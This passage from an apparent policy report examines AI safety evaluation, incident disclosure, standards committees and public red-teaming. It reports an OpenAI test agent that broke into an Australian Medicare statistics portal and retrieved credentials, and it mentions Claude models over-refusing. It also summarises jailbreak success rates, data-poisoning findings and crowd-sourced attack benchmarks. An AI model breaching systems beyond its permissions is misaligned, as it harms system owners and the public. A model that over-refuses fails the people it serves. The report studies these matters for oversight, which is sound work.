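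Developers also worry that outside evaluations could produce evidence against them in court. Charnock and colleagues describe how a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that invites evaluators in takes a similar risk, which a rival can avoid by refusing them. Companies that cooperate can therefore end up worse off under a voluntary system, which is a reason to make outside evaluation compulsory for every leading developer.

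The quality of evaluations varies too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", provided they are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. Some caution is reasonable because a simple mistake in method can make a result badly misleading. But quality also falls when evaluators have poor access, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation and in some early tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

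These concerns justify background checks, secure rooms and removing real secrets from reports. They are a much weaker reason to let a company's communications staff approve the text, because a lawyer or security specialist could check for secrets without judging how the findings will look.

Strict security is compatible with stronger independence, as bank inspections show. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable office, and the inspectors can read its systems but not change them. The bank can't cancel the inspection just because it dislikes the results.

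## How does knowledge about AI risks reach people outside the labs?

Very few evaluators will work inside a developer's offices. Everyone else learns about AI risks from summaries of public research, from warnings shared under agreements, or from the developer itself. The channels with the most members mostly carry published work. Unpublished evidence reaches far fewer people, usually chosen by the developer.

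### What developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel for sharing risk information between rival companies. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to tell one another about weaknesses and dangerous abilities in their models, and about threats from people who misuse them. Members can therefore learn about unpublished problems, though each company decides what to share. The agreement gives governments, academics and other developers no right to see this information.

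AI companies occasionally publish what they learn from testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of how often models make up answers, which made them less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that its test set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in some tasks.

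### Expert reports

The *International AI Safety Report* involves many more countries but relies on published research. The British government commissioned it, AISI houses its secretariat, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Over 30 countries and organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, back the report, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025). They seem to back it by nominating members of the advisory panel, which doesn't mean that a government agrees with the findings.

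AISI tests unreleased models, but a synthesis of the literature can use its results only after AISI publishes them. The November 2025 update, one such synthesis for governments, reports that skilled attackers get past models' safeguards within ten attempts about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can compromise a model. It also reports that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody knows how well the frameworks work. Outsiders can count the frameworks because companies publish them, but they would need to see what happens inside the companies to judge whether the frameworks work.

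The UN General Assembly created a second expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. According to Sengupta, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members from every region on 5 February 2026. The founding resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so researchers from the United States and China, who dominate the field, can't dominate the panel. Its annual reports are meant to synthesise existing research, and it can't demand a developer's records. A member from a country without a major developer can challenge how others interpret the evidence, but depends on what developers and evaluators choose to publish.

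Incident databases are open to anyone, but an incident can't appear in them until someone makes it public, which took three months in one Australian case in 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite figures from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. The monitor works from news reports, so part of the rise probably comes from greater press interest.

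### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. For one task, the model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

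In November, the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline, and most of the dates in the table come from it. The details for early September come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), and those for 22 and 24 September come from WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

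| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | OpenAI |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman in California | Still only OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody at the agency noticed the email |
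| 11 September | Services Australia found the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | The team and some of the agency's technology executives |
| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI safety institute | Central government |
| 22 September | OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing | Central government, now in more detail |
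| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling Australia. The news then took nine days to pass through the government.

OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might otherwise never have discovered the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 graphics processors to search 50 petabytes of data. A government institute could not have run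 this review itself because OpenAI holds the records.

The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But another attacker could have used the same flaw in the meantime, and the portal's owner did not need a full account to start fixing it. Even after the wait, OpenAI's account was incomplete. Its email said that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials such as passwords or keys, but its public statement on 28 September said that the model had retrieved some. Both said that the model did not access patients' records.

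OpenAI also had a reason for using the public inbox, since organisations set up such addresses for outsiders to report security flaws. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But OpenAI's email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and a tip about a flaw is less urgent than news that someone has already used it. The government was slow too. Australia's AI safety institute, which belongs to the Network and would have been an obvious place to send a warning, heard nine days after OpenAI's email.

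OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and has changed its practice. Kwon said the company would now notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It also monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

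### Did OpenAI have a duty to tell Australia?

Australian law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose that its bot had breached a health system. New laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), but experts were still discussing whether to extend such a rule to AI companies that cause one. If the rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to disclose the breach by 15 August. Australia also has a scheme for reporting breaches of personal data, but this breach does not seem to have exposed any.

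According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report breaches and would welcome a legal duty to do so. Australia also had no AI law like the one that lets the European Commission demand information from developers.

No court or prosecutor seems to have ruled on whether the breach itself was a crime. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a newspaper report reposted by HeadTopics, says that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist raised the point, and the federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

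On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, which is sensible because fear of prosecution gives developers a reason not to search their records. The law is due in parliament in 2027, and it is still unclear how long companies will have to report an incident. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

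A legal deadline will help only if the organisations that receive reports act on them. Auditors found that Services Australia had itself reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). OpenAI's 29-day delay was not unusual by that standard.

### Published and withheld discoveries about encryption

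Services Australia could close its portal and move the data to safer systems, but replacing a widely used encryption method takes years, so publicizing a weakness in one can do more harm than good. In late 2026 Anthropic published one set of discoveries about encryption in full, while both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of others.

The published results concern lattice cryptography, which protects data with geometric problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers presenting results found by an unreleased Claude model, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than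 exponential time as the problem gets bigger. For example (using illustrative formulas, not the paper's own), for a problem of size *n* = 1,024, an exponential method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take 2¹⁰²⁴, while a quasi-polynomial method that needs *n* to the power log₂ *n* would take 2¹⁰⁰, which is still an enormous number. The attack would also need a far more powerful quantum computer than anyone has built.

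Outsiders could check all of this because Anthropic published computer-verifiable proofs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main US lattice-based standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

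The withheld discoveries concern encryption now in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some current encryption systems, Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, according to a Greek translation of the statement in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*.

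| | Lattice results | Withheld discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Some lattice problems, but not the main US standards | Some encryption now in use, but not the US post-quantum standards |
| Who can examine the details | Anyone | The US government and whoever else it or the companies choose |
| Who has assessed the danger | An outside panel and NIST | US security agencies, which see no immediate and widespread threat |
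| Official advice | Continue moving to post-quantum methods | Move faster |

The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had also been briefed but could not give all the details yet. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the unpublished discoveries exist and are separate from the lattice results, but it is unclear how much it knows about them. Other governments have to decide which systems to replace first, which is difficult if they don't know which methods are weak.

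### Is secrecy justified?

The best argument for withholding the details is that attackers could use them long before most organisations could protect themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the deadline for upgrading their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, while US and British officials have set a goal of 2031 for others. The NSA warns that attackers are also collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Upgrading can't protect data that has already been stolen. Most organisations don't need to know the method, because their response will be the same either way.

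However, secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the claim that there is no immediate threat, although they could check the lattice results. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines", according to their statement in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Without the dates, the public can't tell how promptly the companies told the government. Vague warnings can also cause alarm, and Axios described how hard it is to warn people without creating panic or helping attackers (ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*).

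The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser replied to the calls for restriction that same week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs, so slowing research would leave defenders less prepared without stopping attackers from finding the same weaknesses.

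This argument against restricting research is compatible with keeping some results secret for a time, and Goldwasser herself favours careful disclosure. The distinction between research and results matters because the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the companies cited Goldwasser in their statement. They appear to be continuing the research while restricting its results. Their commercial interest in avoiding a pause doesn't make the argument wrong.

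The companies' experience supports Goldwasser. Two rivals found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third developer could probably do the same. In AISI's tests, Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking. Hacking is a different skill from finding new mathematics, and the unreleased models behind the discoveries may have a longer lead. Even so, others could well find the weaknesses before 2031. Secrecy therefore mainly gains time, and the case for it weakens as that time passes. In the meantime, a panel like the one that assessed the lattice results could examine the withheld findings in confidence and publish its opinion of the danger. Other governments would then not have to rely only on the word of two companies and the US government.

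### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and online, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is the most recent international attempt to share warnings more widely. Macron said the participants had promised "better sharing of alerts in the event of a serious incident", better independent evaluation and more accountability for developers (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). Developers would also disclose known risks, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

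The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Call, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). So did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations, including SaferAI and Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did Britain or Japan, although their prime ministers took part in the meeting. The Call remains open to new signatories.

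Two major developers have promised to share alerts, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. What counts as a "serious incident" is also unclear. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so OpenAI could have argued that the promise did not cover it. The cryptography discoveries were serious, but they weren't an incident in the usual sense, and the companies would have had good reasons not to share the details with every signatory.

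## Who writes the standards, and what influence do civil society and the public have?

The companies and governments that signed the Paris Call promised better independent evaluation but did not define it. Detailed rules come mostly from technical standards and codes of practice. Many of the people who write the standards come from companies, and developers had special access to the drafting of the EU's code. Civil society groups can join most of these discussions, and there is good evidence that they do, but much less evidence that they change the outcome, partly because the committees keep their records private. The public has taken part mainly by testing models, and developers have rarely said that these tests led them to change anything.

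### How a standard gains legal force

A technical standard is an agreed document on how to do something, such as how to manage the risks of an AI system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Each participating country's national standards body casts one vote. Companies, universities and charities have no vote of their own, so they join a national body, often for a fee, and try to influence its position.

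Europe has a parallel system run by CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, including some from outside the EU, such as Britain's. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Larger countries' votes count for more in its final decisions.

Following a standard is usually voluntary, but if a company follows a European "harmonised standard", the law presumes that it complies with the rules the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. The table gives the main steps, mostly from the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

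| Step | Who decides | What civil society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a standard | The Commission | Give its views when the Commission consults it |
| Drafting | Experts in working groups, by consensus | Send experts and propose text |
| Public enquiry | The committee, which considers the comments | Comment on the draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Try to persuade a national body |
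| Legal approval | The Commission, which checks the standard against the law | No formal role |
| Objection after approval | The Commission, if a member state or the European Parliament objects | Ask a government or the Parliament to object |

The public enquiry is the most open step. Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country with an interest in a draft can comment on it, even if they don't belong to that country's standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). But the enquiry comes late, after experts have settled the draft's structure and most of its wording.

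The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC approved the first, EN 18286, in June 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to have a quality management system.

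EN 18286 therefore covers a company's procedures, and following it does not prove that a particular system is safe. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, pointed out that a company could follow every step for finding bias in its data and still sell a system that discriminates. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so there may be no outside assessor to interpret a vague standard strictly.

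Some of the questions are also political. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. The AI Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but does not define how much risk that is. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to settle such questions.

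### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of these experts. The best public count is in *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. It also looked at three national committees that help decide how their countries vote.

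| Committee | People counted | Business | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

More than half of the corporate representatives on JTC 21 worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for US ones. Most European companies had one representative each, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

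The Commission disputes that industry dominates. It told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a March 2025 questionnaire. But it had earlier acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority.

Consultants may explain much of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies. If the consultants had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would have been only 38 per cent. A consultant might work for a large technology company or have no client with an interest in the standard, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how they described themselves.

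A count of people also doesn't show how multinationals use the national system. A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each one. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw employees of one company support each other from different national delegations.

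Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, including Ireland's. The leader of a delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, which limits the company's control. But an officer in one national committee said that only about 20 people followed the detailed work closely and at most five wrote the text. In such a small group, one well-prepared employee could have a lot of influence.

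Companies have good reason to help write the standards, because they know how AI systems work and have to apply the standards themselves. The Commission regards their expertise as essential, and standards that engineers couldn't follow wouldn't protect anyone. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the narrower concern that only large multinationals can afford to keep teams of suitable experts in the process, while small firms, charities and universities struggle to contribute consistently.

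### What a seat costs

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, but the time required is probably the greater burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described gathering feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. An expert from another nonprofit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that might otherwise be absent. These organisations can join the discussions but not vote. The grant figures are annual averages and cover the organisations' work on all standards, not only those for AI.

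| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on widening participation |

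This is more support than civil society gets in many other AI forums, and two of the four organisations lead groups. But the funding does not cover all the relevant work. Many European standards begin as international ones, and a place in JTC 21 does not include one in SC 42. Dornier said following both would require twice the resources.

SC 42 appears to be less diverse than JTC 21, though the evidence is limited. In early 2025 a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The most recent figures that Corporate Europe Observatory could find on participation in ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, in which nongovernmental organisations supplied 3 per cent of participants. The study is too old to be much evidence about participation in AI standards.

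The details also matter outside Europe, because other countries often follow EU rules, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". Okolo and Raji warn that this pushes countries in the Global South towards frameworks that overlook their needs. A country such as Kenya can vote in ISO but not in CEN or CENELEC.

### When does attendance become influence?

A group has influence if the result would have been different without it. A change that the group asked for, others resisted, and the final text kept would be better evidence of this than a count of meetings attended or comments sent, which shows only participation. If several groups asked for the same change, it would still be hard to tell which of them mattered. A group might also have prevented a change for the worse, which the final text would not show.

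A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, comes closest to meeting this test. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in the committee SC 42. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. The Microsoft employee was also editing the European version.

Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 was about organisations, whereas the Act regulates products. They also disagreed about the meaning of "risk", which in the ISO standard was risk to the organisation and in the Act is risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert who sat on both committees said that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

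The argument delayed the work by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. The result was EN 18286. The companies did not get the standard they had reportedly wanted, despite their numbers and having a Microsoft employee as editor.

It is harder to say who stopped them. The Commission had the strongest position, because no standard gains legal force in the EU without its approval. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that ANEC and its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that protect consumers. This is good evidence that ANEC took part, but it doesn't show which sentences, if any, ANEC changed. To find out, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and the name of the organisation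 that made each comment.

### The dispute over secrecy

CEN and CENELEC keep most of that material private. Under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal without consent who else took part or whom they worked for. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was allowing private bodies to write rules with legal effect behind closed doors. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

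The Commission replied that drafts are not yet law. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards. It added that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude AI companies.

That last point is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because the committee could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone. The commercial argument is also weaker for a list of names than for a draft standard, since few customers would buy a standard to find out who wrote it.

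The EU's Court of Justice found in 2024 an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter to the Commission that the court took no position on access to minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with reviewing the substance of standards and working to involve civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

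### Drafting the EU code of practice

The harmonised standards cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice, which asks developers to use outside evaluators. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions.

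Developers could discuss the text with the chairs in dedicated workshops, which other stakeholders did not attend. The chairs were responsible for the drafts, so Corporate Europe Observatory probably overstated the developers' role when it expected them to do most of the work as a result. But a workshop does give a company a chance to answer objections and suggest compromises. A charity that sends written comments may never learn why the chairs rejected them.

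The December 2024 draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. In one of the most important changes between drafts, the March 2025 version moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. The final code, published in July 2025, requires these developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other large-scale risks, including to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones to pursue.

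This change reduced what developers had to test, and it came after they had met the chairs privately, but neither fact proves that the developers caused it. The AI Act defines the risks in question as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler systems can also discriminate, and the chairs could have moved discrimination for that reason alone. The final code also kept its requirement for outside evaluators, which many developers had little commercial reason to want. Notes from the workshops would help show which arguments persuaded the chairs.

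The Ombudsman also investigated possible gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Anjinho closed that inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)). Reuel and colleagues found that developers' release reports had meanwhile become less informative about environmental impact.

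### New Delhi and the UN dialogue

In 2025, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi launched a project called MAP-AI, partly to increase civil society and academic influence at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Sengupta wrote a briefing for the project's participants.

More than 100 countries took part in the summit. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* counts 88 countries that signed the final declaration and describes them as more representative than before. It lists 75 per cent of the signatories as Global South and 35 per cent as Global North, but these figures add up to 110 per cent, so at least one is wrong.

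Research ICT Africa, a policy research group, thought the declaration's governance commitments were thin. The declaration was not binding, and its initiatives were voluntary. One of them, the Trusted AI Commons, is a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that could help countries with little testing capacity. But the declaration did not resolve how poorer countries would get the computing power and money they needed.

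The group took part in events away from the main venue with MAP-AI and other partners. It wanted more attention to harms that people in its region already face, including targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. Its account describes these discussions and its own plans, but does not identify any passage in the declaration that civil society changed. The summit's broader themes matched some of the group's concerns, though India had its own reasons for putting development and inclusion on the agenda.

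The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is supposed to include civil society alongside governments, companies and scientists. Civil society groups made statements at online consultations before the July 2026 meeting, and some also wrote to the co-chairs about the terms of participation.

On 3 July, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They called for an end to the extraction of labour and resources from poorer countries, action against corporate impunity, fairer data rules, and publicly funded computing power for the whole world. They also wanted to apply a principle from climate agreements under which countries share a problem but richer ones accept more of the burden.

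Public computing is the demand most relevant to safety evaluation, since it could let researchers run tests without free credits from a developer. The other demands concern who profits from AI and who is harmed by it, which is a much broader idea of harm than the one behind most tests of hacking or biological weapons. The statement shows what these groups wanted from the Dialogue. A later commitment that governments had not already planned, such as money for shared computers, would be evidence that the groups had influence.

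### Tests by the public and nonprofits

People who have no seat on a committee can still look for faults in a model. The table compares four such efforts.

| Test | Who took part | What it produced | Did a developer change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 people | More than 17,000 conversations with eight models | No clear public evidence |
| Singapore challenge, 2024 | More than 350 people from nine Asian countries | More than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages | No clear public evidence |
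| African benchmark, 2026 | 320 people | 4,216 tests | None reported |
| Voting answers, 2026 | A nonprofit | Error rates for chatbots | Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers |

The DEF CON exercise took place at a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, with White House support. Participants each had 50 minutes to try to make models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI misbehave, choosing from 21 challenges such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, published the results in 2024. The exercise showed that thousands of people could test models in a few days, but it is hard to trace any particular change in a model to their findings.

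Singapore's challenge relied more on local knowledge. Specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore to test four models, and a larger group took part online. The models were Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which was built in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. Participants used English and their own languages to look for cultural bias. IMDA's report gives developers examples, but they decide whether to use them.

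### How the African benchmark was made

The data science platform Zindi ran the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge from 20 March to 19 April 2026, with support from GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. Participants submitted 42,329 attacks, according to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), and about one in ten reached the final benchmark.

Zindi first removed incomplete entries and near-copies. Two automated judges, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, then scored each remaining attack out of 20 for qualities such as whether it had made the target model fail and whether it was specific to a culture. Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. Finally, an attack had to work consistently when the organisers repeated it.

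tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) gives the number of languages as eight, while Zindi gives it as 18. Both are understandable, because the eight most common languages make up 95 per cent of the tests. Swahili alone accounts for a third. The remaining 5 per cent, about 210 tests, has to cover the other ten languages and any prompts that mix languages, so the benchmark can say little about most of them.

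The automated judges are a larger weakness, because such judges were unreliable in Swahili in the Network's agent exercise. Zindi's description of its process does not mention native speakers checking the verdicts. If the judges missed a harmful answer in Hausa, they could have rejected a good test. Repeating an attack would not solve this, because a judge could make the same mistake every time.

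The participants wrote the attacks, but the organisers chose the scoring system and the target models. The most common categories, harmful instructions and illegal activity, are similar to those in many English benchmarks. The top five places shared $5,000 in prize money, or about $1.19 for each test in the benchmark. This was a cheap way to collect tests, and most contributors received no prize money.

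The benchmark's publishers have released no scores for individual models. Every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model, so a model that fails half of the tests would not necessarily give harmful answers to half of the dangerous requests it receives in normal use. The tests would be better for comparing models or checking whether a developer had fixed a known weakness. Tech.africa points out that their value now depends on whether companies use them and publish the results.

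### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 per cent.

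Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had run part of the test through an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. The website results matter more, because most voters would use the website or an app.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, which is the clearest sign in the four cases that an outside test affected a product, although the claim comes from the company itself. The test may have been easier to act on than a large collection of attacks because it covered named products and questions whose answers anyone could look up, and because an election was close. A company can also correct voting information without retraining the model, for example by directing the chatbot to an official source. Asking Copilot the same questions again would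 show whether its answers had improved.

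## What would wider participation require, and what speaks against it?

Anyone with an internet connection can check what a chatbot says about voting, but testing hacking ability, or safety in ten languages, requires access to models, money for computers and staff, and people who can decide what counts as harm. A country that wants to make testing mandatory also needs a law. There is a serious objection to each of these requirements. The objections are strongest against giving many governments early access to the most dangerous models, and much weaker against testing released models in more languages.

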